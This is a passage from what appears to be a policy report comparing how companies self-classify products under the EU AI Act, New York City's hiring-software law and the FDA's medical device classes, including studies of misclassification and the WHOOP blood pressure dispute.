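The ranking tool "scores applicants and suggests the best five to interview". The European Commission's examples include a very similar product, which it considers high-risk even though recruiters can override the ranking, because the scores are a primary input to their decisions. An exemption almost certainly would not apply, since a suitability score uses personal data to evaluate a person, which is profiling. This description would hold up if checked, because it is accurate and puts the program in the highest tier of the three.

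The Commission would exempt a CV database that "organises applications so that recruiters can search them", but the company would have to document its assessment and register the system. The Commission calls this a narrow procedural task but cites the condition for preparatory tasks, which is unhelpful for a developer that has to name the condition it relies on. The program as built would not fit the description, because it still scores people. Hiding the score behind an optional setting probably wouldn't make it qualify, because the technical documentation would still describe the function. If the company removed the scoring, the exemption should hold.

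A company says its document assistant "compares any text with any set of criteria", and its terms of service forbid use in recruitment. On that description, the program isn't on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the company has nothing to register. An authority would want to see the rest of the company's material, and a template called "CV screening" or a testimonial from an HR manager would be enough for it to reject the description. But if the company really sells the program to law firms for comparing contracts, and its materials consistently rule out hiring, the authority could well accept the description, even though the program could still score CVs.

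The company could also keep its matching software and stay off the list by selling to job seekers instead of employers. The European Commission gives the example of a tool that compares a candidate's CV with a vacancy and suggests changes to the CV. This tool is not on the list, because the candidate starts and controls the process and nobody else sees the results. Its calculations could be nearly identical to those in the ranking tool.

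These cases are fairly easy, but others in the draft are much harder to tell apart. The draft exempts a searchable CV database, but it treats a sourcing tool as high-risk if recruiters enter criteria such as years of experience and the tool produces a shortlist of matching people from sources that include the agency's own CV database. A recruiter who searches the exempt database for "nurse, five years' experience" also gets a list of matching people. The Commission would presumably say that the sourcing tool does more of the selecting, but a good search function sorts its results by relevance, and it isn't clear when that becomes ranking. Two careful developers with similar products could easily classify them differently.

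Adding one feature can also change a product's tier. A program that writes job descriptions from a recruiter's own list of tasks and qualifications is exempt in the draft. If the program determines which qualifications the job needs, it is high-risk, because those requirements affect who gets hired. A product manager might add that feature in a routine update without considering the legal effect.

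An authority that disagrees with the company's classification can change it, and can fine the company if it chose the lower tier to get around the rules. But the authority first has to know the program exists. It could find the CV database in the EU register, but would have to learn of the document assistant another way, such as through a complaint from a rejected applicant, who may not know what software the employer used.

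### The dispute over registration

The Commission's original proposal in 2021 made every listed use high-risk. The exemption emerged from the 2023 negotiations between the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments. Parliament had wanted developers to notify a national authority if they thought a listed system posed no significant risk, and the authority would have had three months to object. The negotiators settled instead on the four conditions and the developer's own assessment. Civil-society groups objected that companies would decide for themselves whether the rules applied to them, and Parliament's legal service warned during the talks that the exemption would create legal uncertainty. The duty to register exempted systems partly addressed the first objection by letting others see which companies were using the exemption.

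In November 2025 the Commission proposed dropping that duty as part of a package meant to reduce compliance costs. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together national data protection authorities, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, opposed the proposal in a joint opinion on 20 January 2026. They argued that it would weaken accountability and encourage developers to claim the exemption without good grounds.

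Lawmakers kept the registration requirement for systems that developers classify as not high-risk, but shortened the form. In recital 22 of the amending regulation, the European Union calls registration "crucial for effective market surveillance and public accountability" but says it should be simpler and more proportionate. The regulation deletes two of the items that Annex VIII requires developers to submit: a short summary of the grounds for treating the system as not high-risk, and the list of member states where it is available. Developers must still give the system's purpose and name the condition they rely on for the classification.

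The data protection bodies had the stronger argument about incentives. In Kaplow and Shavell's model, an authority should look hardest at people who report the least harmful category, and the register gives authorities a list of such claims. Without the register, a developer could exempt a system and expect nobody to ask for the assessment, because nobody would know the assessment existed.

The shorter form is a more doubtful compromise. Authorities lose little, since they can request the full assessment. A rival company, a journalist or an employer thinking of buying the system can't, so they will see that the developer claims its system performs a "preparatory task", but not why. The shorter form also saves developers little time, because they still have to write down their reasons for the internal assessment, and summarising them would probably take an hour or two.

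### Products launched before the deadline

Some developers won't have to classify their products for years. Under the European Union's amended transition rules, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply is exempt from them until its design changes significantly. If at least one unit was lawfully sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A company that launches a CV-ranking tool in November 2027 can keep selling it unchanged without meeting the high-risk requirements, while a competitor that launches an identical tool in January 2028 has to comply from the start.

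Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if they are never changed, while private employers' systems have no such deadline. But hiring software rarely stays the same for long, so the value of launching early will depend on which changes authorities accept as minor. Changing the colour scheme is clearly minor, but replacing the language model that processes CVs may not be.

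## How often self-classification goes wrong

Nobody has yet measured how often developers put their AI products in the wrong tier under the AI Act. Authorities won't have a record of corrections until the high-risk rules apply, and researchers can't count mistakes without correct answers to compare with. Most studies have tested how well people classify systems when they gain nothing from a particular answer. New York City offers better evidence about self-interest, because employers there have been deciding since 2023 whether a law on hiring software applies to them.

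### Experts reviewing other companies' products

In early 2023 appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes the use of AI in business, tried to classify 106 AI systems from areas such as purchasing and customer service. In *AI Act: Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective* (2023), Liebl and Klein judged that 19 were high-risk and 44 were low-risk, and that one might be illegal. They couldn't classify the other 42 (40%).

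The 40% figure is now mostly of historical interest. The Act was still a draft when Liebl and Klein did their study, and they couldn't tell, for example, whether AI with a safety function counted as a "safety component" if a backup system would prevent any harm. They also worked from short public descriptions and accepted that more detail might have settled some cases. Developers know far more about their own products, so the share who would be unable to classify them is probably below 40%.

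The uncertainty was concentrated in certain areas. Nine of the ten human resources systems were high-risk and 13 of the 14 marketing systems were low-risk, but seven of the ten in accounting and finance were unclear. This was partly because the draft covered systems used on behalf of law enforcement, and Liebl and Klein couldn't tell whether that included systems banks use for legally required money laundering checks. Self-classification may therefore work well for some kinds of product and badly for others.

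A newer and larger study, the appliedAI Institute's *Risky Business or Safe Bets?*, used the adopted Act but was finished before the July 2026 amendments. Software collected 2,451 AI uses from the websites of 628 German start-ups, five language models voted on each use's risk tier, and two human experts reviewed the results. The reviewers couldn't classify 69 of the start-ups, or 11%. Public descriptions may not be enough to determine the tier. For example, shift-planning software might be low-risk if it relies on expected customer numbers and high-risk if it relies on employees' characteristics.

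The fall from 40% to 11% may reflect a difference in method rather than a clearer law. The newer study counted start-ups instead of systems and gave each start-up the tier of its riskiest product, so a company with one clearly high-risk product may count as classified even if its other products were hard to classify. When the reviewers disagreed with the models or each other, they discussed the case and chose the "most reasonable" tier.

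The language models matched the reviewers' final answer for 501 of the 559 start-ups that the reviewers could classify, or about 90%. In 57 of the 58 mismatches, the models chose too high a tier, including 49 low-risk start-ups that they called high-risk. They missed none of the 142 that the reviewers considered high-risk. However, the reviewers saw the models' answers first, which may have influenced them, and the study ignored the exemption in Article 6(3), so some of the 142 may not be high-risk. The models were also from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones might do better.

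Still, the direction of the errors is interesting because a language model doesn't have to pay for compliance. If developers mostly put similar products in too low a tier, unclear wording alone would be a poor explanation. The comparison would only be suggestive, since the models' instructions could have biased them toward higher tiers.

### Practitioners using the rules

The closest thing to an error rate for people classifying AI systems comes from a small experiment at Delft University of Technology. Hanif, Constantino Torres and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, asked 16 people who work with AI to place systems in the draft Act's four risk tiers. Seven of the participants had a legal background. Each person classified four systems using the draft's provisions, then four more using a decision tree, a series of branching questions that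 leads to a tier.

The researchers scored only the answers about four systems whose tier was clear from the draft itself, such as a spam filter and a chatbot.

| Group | Correct without the tree | Correct with the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Non-lawyers | 61.1% | 66.7% |
| Lawyers | 71.4% | 78.6% |

These percentages are imprecise because they come from only 32 answers without the tree and 32 with it. The improvement amounts to one more correct answer from the lawyers and one from the non-lawyers. Everyone used the tree second, and *Tough Decisions?*, a shorter account of the same experiment by Hanif, Constantino and colleagues, acknowledges that participants may have learned as they went along. Participants also spent less than two minutes per case on average, and a company would presumably take longer over a decision that could cost it €1 million. Even so, participants got about a third of the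 easy cases wrong, which is not encouraging.

Hanif and colleagues also measured how much participants agreed with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. With the tree, agreement rose from 0.32 to 0.44 on the clear cases but fell from 0.23 to 0.09 on four harder ones. All of these values are too low to support even tentative conclusions about a shared answer. A list of questions can help people notice a rule they would otherwise miss, but it can't resolve cases where the law itself is unclear.

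For example, the draft classified software that recognises patients' emotions as high-risk, but nearly half of the participants put it in a lower tier because they thought a system designed to help patients wouldn't seriously threaten anyone's rights. A developer could sincerely believe the same about its own product, and an authority would find it hard to distinguish that belief from self-interest.

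In *Self-Service or Not?* (Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner, 2025), 78 employees of one very large company used a web-based decision tree to classify AI systems under the adopted EU AI Act. Researchers watched 11 of them classify systems from their own work, and the other 67 used the tool alone. Of those 67, 21 reported difficulty with particular questions. Nine named the question about whether another EU product law covers the system and requires a third-party assessment. Answering it can require detailed knowledge of 20 separate laws.

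The study didn't score anyone's answers against a correct tier, so 21 out of 67 is a rate of reported difficulty, not of error. The error rate could be lower, because people who struggle with a question may still get it right, or higher, because people who confidently misread a question wouldn't report difficulty. For instance, someone who knows what "safety component" means in machinery law may apply that meaning without noticing that the AI Act defines the term differently.

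The researchers saw some of the observed employees choose wrong tiers. Several answered the question about banned practices by considering how someone might misuse their system rather than its intended purpose. That mistake would tend to put a product in too high a tier. Schnitzer and colleagues also found that people were less confident about systems that had many functions or were still in development. Half of the observed employees who rated the statement agreed that they felt confident classifying a system with the tool alone.

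Broad products may become harder to classify as more companies sell AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act assumes a system has clear boundaries when it goes on sale and a fairly stable risk afterwards. If an office agent can both book travel and screen job applicants, its developer may struggle to name the purpose that determines its tier.

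### New York employers and the hiring law

Participants in these studies saved nothing by choosing a low tier, but employers in New York City can avoid legal requirements by doing so. Local Law 144, in effect since July 2023, covers certain automated tools for hiring and promotion. An employer that uses one must have an independent auditor test it for race and gender bias every year, post the results and notify applicants. The law effectively has two tiers, covered and not covered, and the employer decides which applies.

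A tool is covered if it substantially assists or replaces human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's score alone, giving the score more weight than any other criterion or using it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers can therefore buy identical software and have different duties. An employer that weights the score and the interview equally doesn't need an audit, and a job applicant can't check the weighting.

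In *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 student investigators acting as job seekers checked 391 employers about five months after the law took effect. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Nobody knows how many of the employers used a covered tool, so the roughly 95% without an audit report were not necessarily breaking the law. The share of covered employers that had posted an audit would be about 9% if half of the 391 used a covered tool, about 46% if one in ten did, and 100% if only the 18 did.

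The study calls this uncertainty "null compliance" and lists seven possible reasons an investigator might find nothing. Only some of them involve a wrong decision about whether the law applies.

| Possible reason | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The employer has no such tool | No breach |
| It has a tool but doesn't know about the law | Ignorance |
| It has decided that its tool isn't covered | A correct decision, an honest mistake or a convenient reading |
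| It accepts that the tool is covered but is still looking for an auditor | Late compliance, with no mistake about the tier |
| It has an audit but keeps it private to reduce legal risk | Deliberate breach, with no mistake about the tier |
| It has an audit and notifies applicants by email or post | A lawful way to give notice |
| It has posted the documents somewhere hard to find | Poor website design or reluctant compliance |

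Employers have reasons to stay quiet. Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day, a theoretical maximum of $547,500 a year, but a published audit could provide evidence for a more expensive discrimination case. Enforcement relied on complaints, and the researchers knew of none. Applicants can hardly complain about a missing audit if they don't know that the employer uses a covered tool. The value of q in the earlier inequality was therefore close to zero.

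Nearly all the audits the students found reported impact ratios above 0.8, meaning that groups with lower selection rates were selected at more than 80% of the rate of the most-selected group. The 80% threshold is a common rule of thumb in US discrimination cases. Employers with worse results may have kept them private or decided that their tools weren't covered. But developers have good reason to design tools that meet the threshold, so high ratios alone don't prove that employers hid low ones.

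In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department that enforces New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a law firm's briefing, the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised how the department handled complaints and how accurately it reviewed compliance. These criticisms don't show how many employers had wrongly decided that the law didn't apply to them. They do suggest that more inspections alone wouldn't have been enough, because inspectors who misjudge the employers they review will also miss some wrong decisions.

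The AI Act's register of exempted systems would partly avoid New York's problem. But there is no public record of products that developers consider outside the Act's high-risk list, just as there was none for most of the New York employers.

### Governments classifying their own systems

Public bodies don't usually profit from their AI systems, but they may still want to avoid paperwork and delay. Canada and the United States let public bodies classify their own systems but limit their discretion in different ways.

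Under the Canadian Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, federal departments complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they use automated systems to make or support administrative decisions. The questionnaire adds points for risk, for example if a decision has serious effects that are hard to reverse. The total, as a percentage of the maximum, puts the system in one of four impact levels, with boundaries at 25%, 50% and 75%. If a department earns at least 80% of the points available for protective measures, the tool takes 15% off the risk score. A system that scored 55% would drop from level III to level II, which carries lighter requirements.

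Because departments publish their assessments, outsiders can see which answers produced the level and compare them with another department's answers about a similar system. They can't tell from the score whether the answers are true or whether other systems went unassessed. A fixed formula may also encourage officials to adjust a doubtful answer when the score is two points above a boundary. They could do the same under a vague standard, but they wouldn't know exactly how much adjustment they needed.

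US federal agencies use more judgement. An April 2025 memorandum from the Office of Management and Budget, M-25-21, requires them to identify which of their AI uses are "high-impact". Broadly, a use is high-impact if the AI system's output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. The memorandum lists uses it presumes are high-impact, but an agency can decide that a listed use doesn't meet the definition. Because the output has to be a "principal basis" for the decision, an agency can argue, as New York employers can, that a person makes the real decision and the software only helps.

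If public inventories separately mark the listed uses that agencies decided were not high-impact, researchers can compare how often each agency rejects the presumption and ask why some rates are much higher than others. A high rate wouldn't prove that the agency was wrong, since it might use AI for more minor tasks. To judge that, researchers would need to review a sample of the decisions, including some about uses that the agency said were not on the list.

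Neither design provides an error rate by itself. Canada's is better for finding out how an agency reached a level, and the American one for finding decisions where an agency used its discretion to avoid a higher tier. Lawmakers could combine them by requiring anyone who claims an exception to a list to answer a short set of scored questions.

### Ambiguity, ignorance and strategy

A developer may choose the wrong tier because the rule gives no clear answer, because it doesn't know the rule or an important fact, or because it prefers the lower tier and finds a way to justify it. These causes need different remedies, and a remedy for one can make another worse.

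Examples are probably the best remedy for ambiguity. The employees Schnitzer and colleagues studied opened examples and definitions more often than any other help, and found links to the legal text least useful. The researchers recommend an official catalogue of classified systems. The appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database* (2024) is an unofficial catalogue of 641 systems. It has no legal force, and its first batch was the 106 systems from 2023, many of which had an unclear classification.

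The European Commission's draft guidelines also contain many examples. *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* gives 23 July 2026 as the end of the consultation on the draft, a month later than the law firm McCann FitzGerald had reported. For cases that the examples don't settle, Liebl and Klein proposed a central EU portal that would give quick, binding answers, which would go further than guidance because a public authority would decide the tier of those products.

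Ignorance is easier to fix if someone reaches the developer in time. A short questionnaire with questions such as "Does your product screen job applicants?" may be enough for a company that has never heard of the high-risk list. Product-safety law is harder, and an expert may help more with it than another questionnaire. Only six of the 67 employees who used the tool alone clicked for an expert's contact details, but in the follow-up survey the group rated access to an expert as the most helpful form of support. Small companies are less likely to have such an expert on staff, so public advice would probably help them most.

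Examples and advice will do little to stop developers from classifying their systems strategically, and examples can even help a determined developer describe its product in the safest way. Gasiola and colleagues use the term "risk hacking" for choosing whichever interpretation of risk gives the lower tier. For instance, a developer could treat any harm it has never observed as having zero probability, and then collect as little data as possible. Gasiola and colleagues suggest requiring risk estimates under several interpretations. This would be most useful for rules that depend on how likely a harm is, such as the Act's ban on exploiting vulnerable people, and less useful for the Article 6(3) exemption, which the Commission would base on the system's task.

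Deliberate under-classification calls for records, inspections and penalties. New York City could require employers to report any hiring software that ranks or scores applicants and give a reason if they think it isn't covered. This would mean more paperwork for employers and the city, but employers who gave a false reason would leave evidence that they wouldn't leave by staying silent. The appliedAI Institute recommends that authorities reward good-faith efforts and use fines as a last resort. That is sensible for ambiguous rules and first mistakes, but it weakens the deterrent against deliberate under-classification.

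To start separating ambiguity, ignorance and strategy as causes of misclassification, authorities could give a random sample of products to independent reviewers who don't know which tier the developer chose. If the reviewers disagree with each other, the rule is probably ambiguous. If they agree that a product is high-risk and the developer moves it up as soon as someone explains the rule, ignorance is the more likely cause. If internal emails show that the developer knew the rule and rewrote its brochure to avoid it, the misclassification was strategic. The sample would have to include products that developers consider outside the high-risk list, so authorities would need to look for them on company websites, as the appliedAI Institute did.

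About 25% of the start-ups the institute could classify were high-risk, which also provides a rough baseline. If only 5% of similar German companies declare a high-risk product after the rules take effect, authorities would have good reason to investigate, although exemptions and products launched before the deadline could explain part of the gap.

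## How the US Food and Drug Administration assigns device classes

The FDA assigns medical devices to classes by type, so a US manufacturer can't exempt its own product from a higher class the way an EU developer can with a listed AI system. A new type starts in class III by default. But the manufacturer still writes the intended use, and it is usually the first to decide whether the product is a medical device. For software, that has become harder to decide than which class the product belongs in.

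### How device types got their classes

When the Medical Device Amendments became law in May 1976, the FDA had to classify every medical device already on the market. It grouped the devices into generic types, each containing devices similar enough in purpose, design and materials for the same controls to work for all of them. It sent each type to one or more of 16 panels of outside experts, organised by medical specialty (Kessler and Phillips, 2010, *Public Health Effectiveness of the FDA 510(k) Clearance Process*). The panels answered a standard questionnaire and recommended a class. The FDA then published a proposal, took public comments and set the class by regulation.

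Three panels, for instance, examined surgical mesh, the metal or plastic screens that surgeons implant to reinforce weak tissue or bone. All three recommended class II, and the FDA agreed. The regulation applied to every company that made mesh, whatever the company thought of the risk.

According to Kessler and Phillips, a device's class depends on how dangerous it is, how much the FDA knows about its use and technology, and how much control that type of device needs. A harmless device can therefore start in class III just because nobody has yet given the FDA enough evidence about it.

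### Getting a class for a new type

The manufacturer of such a device can ask for a lower class through the De Novo route, which Congress created in 1997. The manufacturer describes the device and its risks, proposes controls to limit those risks, and submits evidence that the controls work. If the FDA agrees, it puts the device in class I or II and writes a regulation for the new type. Manufacturers of similar devices can then use the 510(k) route, which compares a new device with one already on the market. If the FDA refuses, the device stays in class III and needs premarket approval.

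In 2018 the FDA used the De Novo route for IDx-DR, software that looks for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. IntuitionLabs, a software vendor, calls it the first autonomous AI diagnostic system. The FDA put it in class II, so the developer of the next such program didn't have to start from class III.

A company that isn't sure which type its product belongs to can send the FDA a request under section 513(g) of the device law. The FDA replies in writing, normally within 60 days, with its view of the class and the requirements. The process resembles the EU portal that Liebl and Klein proposed for AI systems whose classification is unclear, except that the FDA's reply isn't a binding classification and doesn't authorize the company to sell the product.

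The table compares the routes. The fees come from the FDA's *Medical Device User Fee Amendments (MDUFA)* and apply from October 2026 to September 2027. The 2025 totals come from a search by the consultancy Emergo by UL. The 2026 figures come from the investment bank BTIG's analysis of FDA data, as reported by MedTech Dive (2026).

| Route | Standard fee | Small-business fee | Authorised in 2025 | Authorised January to June 2026 | Average time, January to June 2026 |
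|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 513(g) request | $8,596 | $4,298 | Advice only | Advice only | – |
| 510(k) | $28,653 | $7,163 | 3,238 | 1,669 | About 156 days |
| De Novo | $191,020 | $47,755 | 27 | 14 | Just over 8% longer than a year earlier |
| Premarket approval | $636,732 | $159,183 | 41 | 23 | About 599 days |

A few very slow cases raised the average time for premarket approval, which was about 402 days a year earlier. The FDA is still meeting most of its targets because it sets them in "FDA days", which exclude time spent waiting for a manufacturer to answer questions. The *CDRH Annual Report 2025*, from the FDA's device centre, gives a target of 150 FDA days for De Novo decisions and 180 for most premarket approvals. The FDA's *Agenda for Quarterly Meeting on MDUFA V (FY 2023-2027) Performance* (2026) shows that by the end of March the agency had decided 62 of the 87 premarket approval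 filings from fiscal 2025, including major supplements, and had met the target in 61 of those decisions.

Calendar days matter to a start-up that is running out of money. The FDA's draft agreement with industry for 2028 to 2032 includes a goal for how many calendar days premarket approval should take, which MedTech Dive reports as 285. That is less than half the recent average.

### Moving a type up or down

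The FDA can change the class of a whole type of device after it learns more about it. In 2014 it moved tanning lamps from class I to class II because of the risk of skin cancer. In 2020 it moved software that marks suspicious areas on medical images, such as mammograms, from class III to class II, so later products of that type no longer needed premarket approval.

Congress expected many device types to move to lower classes as experience with them accumulated, but Kessler and Phillips found that this had happened less than planned. The FDA must base a reclassification on public information, and the law largely prevents it from using the data in companies' premarket approval files, which are often the best available. Companies that have already paid for premarket approval also resist reclassification, because the high class keeps competitors out. The FDA gains little from starting a reclassification.

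Moves to a higher class have become more common. The FDA says that reclassification and related actions have stopped manufacturers from using 1,758 older devices as the basis for a 510(k), 1,477 of them since 2012.

Moving a device to a higher class can take decades, as surgical mesh shows. By 2010 the FDA had cleared 547 mesh products under the original class II regulation, including some made from new absorbable materials, and Kessler and Phillips noted that the agency hadn't made special controls for them a priority. In 2016, after 40 years of experience and many reports of injuries, the FDA separated one use of mesh, the repair of pelvic organ prolapse through the vagina, from hernia repair and moved it up to class III.

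### Whether software is a device at all

None of this applies to a product that isn't a medical device. In 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act took several kinds of software out of the legal definition, including some clinical decision support, which helps health professionals choose a diagnosis or treatment. The FDA's current guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed in Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), explains four conditions. The software must meet all of them:

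1. It doesn't acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory tests, or patterns from sensors such as heart monitors.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports a health professional's decision or makes recommendations to that professional. Software for patients doesn't qualify.
4. It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

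The developer applies these conditions itself. If it concludes that the rules don't apply, it has nothing to file, like an EU developer whose AI system is outside the high-risk list. The class III default doesn't change this, because it applies only to devices.

The FDA revised its guidance on decision support on 6 January 2026 and replaced that version on 29 January. Under the 2022 guidance, software that gave a doctor one answer instead of a list of options counted as a device. Now, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the FDA doesn't intend to enforce the device rules, a policy called enforcement discretion. The software is still legally a device, but its developer can sell it without following those rules.

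Whether a program needs FDA review can depend on the time frame of its predictions. The FDA would use its enforcement discretion to leave alone a program that predicts a patient's risk of future heart trouble from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test. If the program predicts the risk over the next 24 hours, it needs FDA review. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, a post on a law firm's blog, point out that the guidance doesn't define the boundary between "24 hours" and "future". They also wonder why the FDA didn't read the exclusion more broadly. Developers get the same result either way, but the FDA can withdraw enforcement discretion if it changes its mind.

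On the same day in January, the FDA revised its policy on general wellness products, such as fitness trackers and meditation apps. *General Wellness* (2026) covers low-risk products intended only for general health or healthy habits. The FDA doesn't intend to examine these products, even to determine whether they are devices. A company may claim that its product helps users "manage stress", but not that it treats an anxiety disorder. It may mention certain chronic diseases, but only to say that a healthy lifestyle may help people avoid them or live well with them.

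The biggest change allows non-invasive wearable sensors to report blood pressure, blood glucose or oxygen levels as wellness information. The conditions include making no medical claims and validating any values that resemble clinical ones. The manufacturer's own tests can count as validation.

Lawyers have reached two different conclusions about how much the January revisions changed, and both seem right because they concern different documents. In *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), the law firm Covington thinks the decision support guidance keeps many existing policies and isn't a fundamental deregulatory shift. Gonzalez and Newberger expect the wellness guidance to bring many more products to market without review.

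Enforcement discretion works like an extra tier below class I. The FDA originally put device types in class I after consulting a panel, publishing a proposal and taking comments. It created the lower tier through guidance instead, and Gonzalez and Newberger note that it issued both January revisions without first asking for public comment.

### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

In May 2025, WHOOP, which makes fitness bands, introduced Blood Pressure Insights, a feature that gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure from readings taken during sleep. The company told the FDA that the feature wasn't intended to diagnose anything and that the wellness exclusion in the Cures Act covered it.

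The FDA rejected both arguments in its 14 July warning letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2025). It said that measuring blood pressure is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, so the feature was a device regardless of WHOOP's disclaimers. It also cited the feature's design, which showed the reading on a green, yellow and orange gauge, and evidence that some customers were using it to monitor hypertension. The FDA had also cleared other blood pressure monitors as devices even though their labels never mentioned hypertension.

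The letter included a fallback argument that the feature wouldn't be low-risk even as a wellness product, because someone with hypertension might see a falsely low reading and put off treatment. The possible results included stroke and heart failure.

In the commentary *WHOOP, There It Is*, medical technology consultant Karow (2026) found fault with both sides. She thought the FDA's theory was too broad, since weight is just as closely associated with diagnosing obesity and shops sell bathroom scales freely. But customers probably did connect WHOOP's feature with medicine, because the company had advertised "medical-grade" insights and sold the feature in its most expensive subscription, alongside functions that the FDA had cleared as medical devices. Users also had to calibrate it with an ordinary blood pressure cuff, which is a medical device.

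Bloomberg Government's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported in August that WHOOP had refused to switch the feature off. The FDA had warned that it could seize products, seek an injunction or impose fines. Instead, its January guidance listed a wrist-worn device that reports blood pressure as an example of a low-risk wellness product, provided the values are validated. The FDA didn't explain in the guidance why a falsely low reading had become less worrying. It also kept its advice to consider whether the agency actively regulates products of the same type, a factor that had counted against WHOOP six months earlier.

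The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. By then WHOOP had removed the "medical-grade" wording and, MedTech Dive reported, moved the boundaries on the dial so that users wouldn't think it was classifying their blood pressure clinically. The closeout letter, *WHOOP, Inc* (2026), said the FDA didn't intend to enforce the device rules against the modified feature. The agency didn't say that the feature was no longer a device or that the agency had been wrong to call it one, and it limited the letter to that version of the product.

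So WHOOP got the outcome it wanted, but the argument about the category was left unresolved. Politics may have helped. Karow says that WHOOP took its case to Robert F. Kennedy Jr, the health secretary, whose department includes the FDA. *Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) reports that less than a month before the warning letter, Kennedy told a congressional committee that he would like all Americans to use wearables, and named WHOOP among them. But the FDA also had a legal reason to retreat, because the "inherently associated" theory left little of the exclusion that Congress wrote. The public record doesn't show whether the political or the legal reason mattered more.

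The case is awkward for companies that complied. Apple and Aktiia, a maker of blood pressure monitors, obtained FDA clearance for related features while WHOOP was still arguing with the agency. In Gonzalez and Newberger's experience, smaller and more cautious companies used to ask the FDA about products that resembled unregulated features on big companies' watches, and the FDA would tell them their products were devices. If asking tends to bring a stricter answer, a company with good lawyers may prefer to launch first and argue later. The new guidance reduces this problem for wearables, but the problem probably persists wherever the boundary between devices and unregulated products is still vague.

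### AI-enabled devices and generative AI

Once a company accepts that its AI product is a device, it nearly always finds an existing device type for it. The FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries on 5 September 2026, by IntuitionLabs' count. Of these, 1,553 (96.2%) came through 510(k), 40 (2.5%) through De Novo and 21 through other routes. The FDA cautions that the list isn't comprehensive.

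The 510(k) share isn't falling as the technology changes. In July 2025 the list had 1,247 entries, including 1,195 from 510(k) and 36 from De Novo, according to the FDA Law Blog's *FDA's Latest Lists for Digital Health Technologies*. It had grown by 367 entries in about 14 months, with 358 coming through 510(k) and only four through De Novo. Many of the listed devices are similar. Carey, in *Radiology drives July FDA AI-enabled medical device update*, found that 58 of the 211 devices in one update shared a single product code, for software that processes radiology images automatically.

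The FDA has so far fitted generative AI products into its existing system rather than creating a separate class for them. IntuitionLabs lists a 2026 clearance for Aidoc's triage software, which is built on a foundation model (a large model that developers can adapt to many tasks). In 2025 the FDA said it would explore ways to tag devices that use such models so that doctors and patients could recognise them.

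Products that only produce text are harder to classify. A language model that reads a patient's notes and proposes a treatment plan to a doctor could fall outside the device definition if the doctor can review the basis for the plan. Under the January guidance, part of the explanation can be a summary of the software's general approach, which a developer can easily supply. But that summary won't explain why the model chose a particular drug for a particular patient. Links to the guideline and the lines in the notes that support the choice would be more useful, provided the model relied on them. If the same product also read the patient's scans, it would be a device.

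The decision support exclusion doesn't cover chatbots for patients, so whether they count as devices depends mainly on what the developer claims. A chatbot marketed as treating anxiety disorders is a device, while one marketed as helping users relax might be a wellness product, even if the same language model gives much the same answers. The FDA's questions for judging whether a product is low risk cover implants, pierced skin and hazards such as lasers, but not how to assess a chatbot that might respond badly to a suicidal user. The FDA could still consider the product's design and how people use it, as it did with WHOOP, but the outcome of that case may make it more reluctant to try.

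The FDA's Digital Health Advisory Committee met in November 2025 to discuss generative AI devices for mental health. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Oversight of General Wellness Products* (2026) reports that questions arose there about how to distinguish wellness products from low-risk devices that the FDA leaves alone and from higher-risk devices that it regulates. According to the Service, the January guidance doesn't specifically address AI-enabled products.

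### Consistency, delay and the pull of old types

Assigned classes have a clear advantage over self-classification because two companies that make the same type of device get the same class, even if one would interpret the rules more favorably. The regulation is public, so a competitor or a hospital can look up the class.

That consistency depends on matching each product to the right type. The Institute of Medicine's *The 510(k) Clearance Process* (2011) found that the FDA had applied its product codes inconsistently and that its classification database was difficult to use. Those problems may have eased since 2011, but someone will always have to interpret a fixed list of types.

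The class III default has a different advantage, which is that the FDA learns about new risks before customers do. A company can't lawfully sell a new kind of device until it gives the agency evidence.

In practice, the FDA has applied the default to the highest class much less strictly than the law suggests. The Institute of Medicine explains that strict application would have forced the FDA either to process ever more premarket approvals or to reclassify device types one at a time, which was slow and laborious. The FDA instead read "substantial equivalence", the test for a 510(k), broadly enough to let many novel devices into the lower classes, and Congress endorsed that reading in 1990. Of about 50,000 devices that manufacturers listed between 2002 and 2007, 67% were exempt from review, 31% had come through 510(k) and only 1% through premarket approval.

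An AI regulator that also defaulted to the top tier would face the same pressure, probably sooner. The FDA's device centre received 21,780 submissions of all kinds in 2025. It had built up its staff over decades, then lost some of them in that year's job cuts. Software companies can also release new products and features far faster than device makers can. A top-tier default might work for a narrow group, such as the most capable models, but if it covered AI products in general, the regulator would soon have to invent shortcuts.

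Delay also changes what companies choose to build and how they describe it. The first manufacturer of a new device type pays the De Novo fee, supplies the evidence and waits, and its competitors can then use the type it created. A company that can plausibly present its AI product as another version of something already on the market saves $162,367 in standard fees and usually several months. The small number of De Novo requests doesn't prove that companies are forcing new products into old types, because most new devices are variations on existing ones.

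## Claiming the tier of an earlier product

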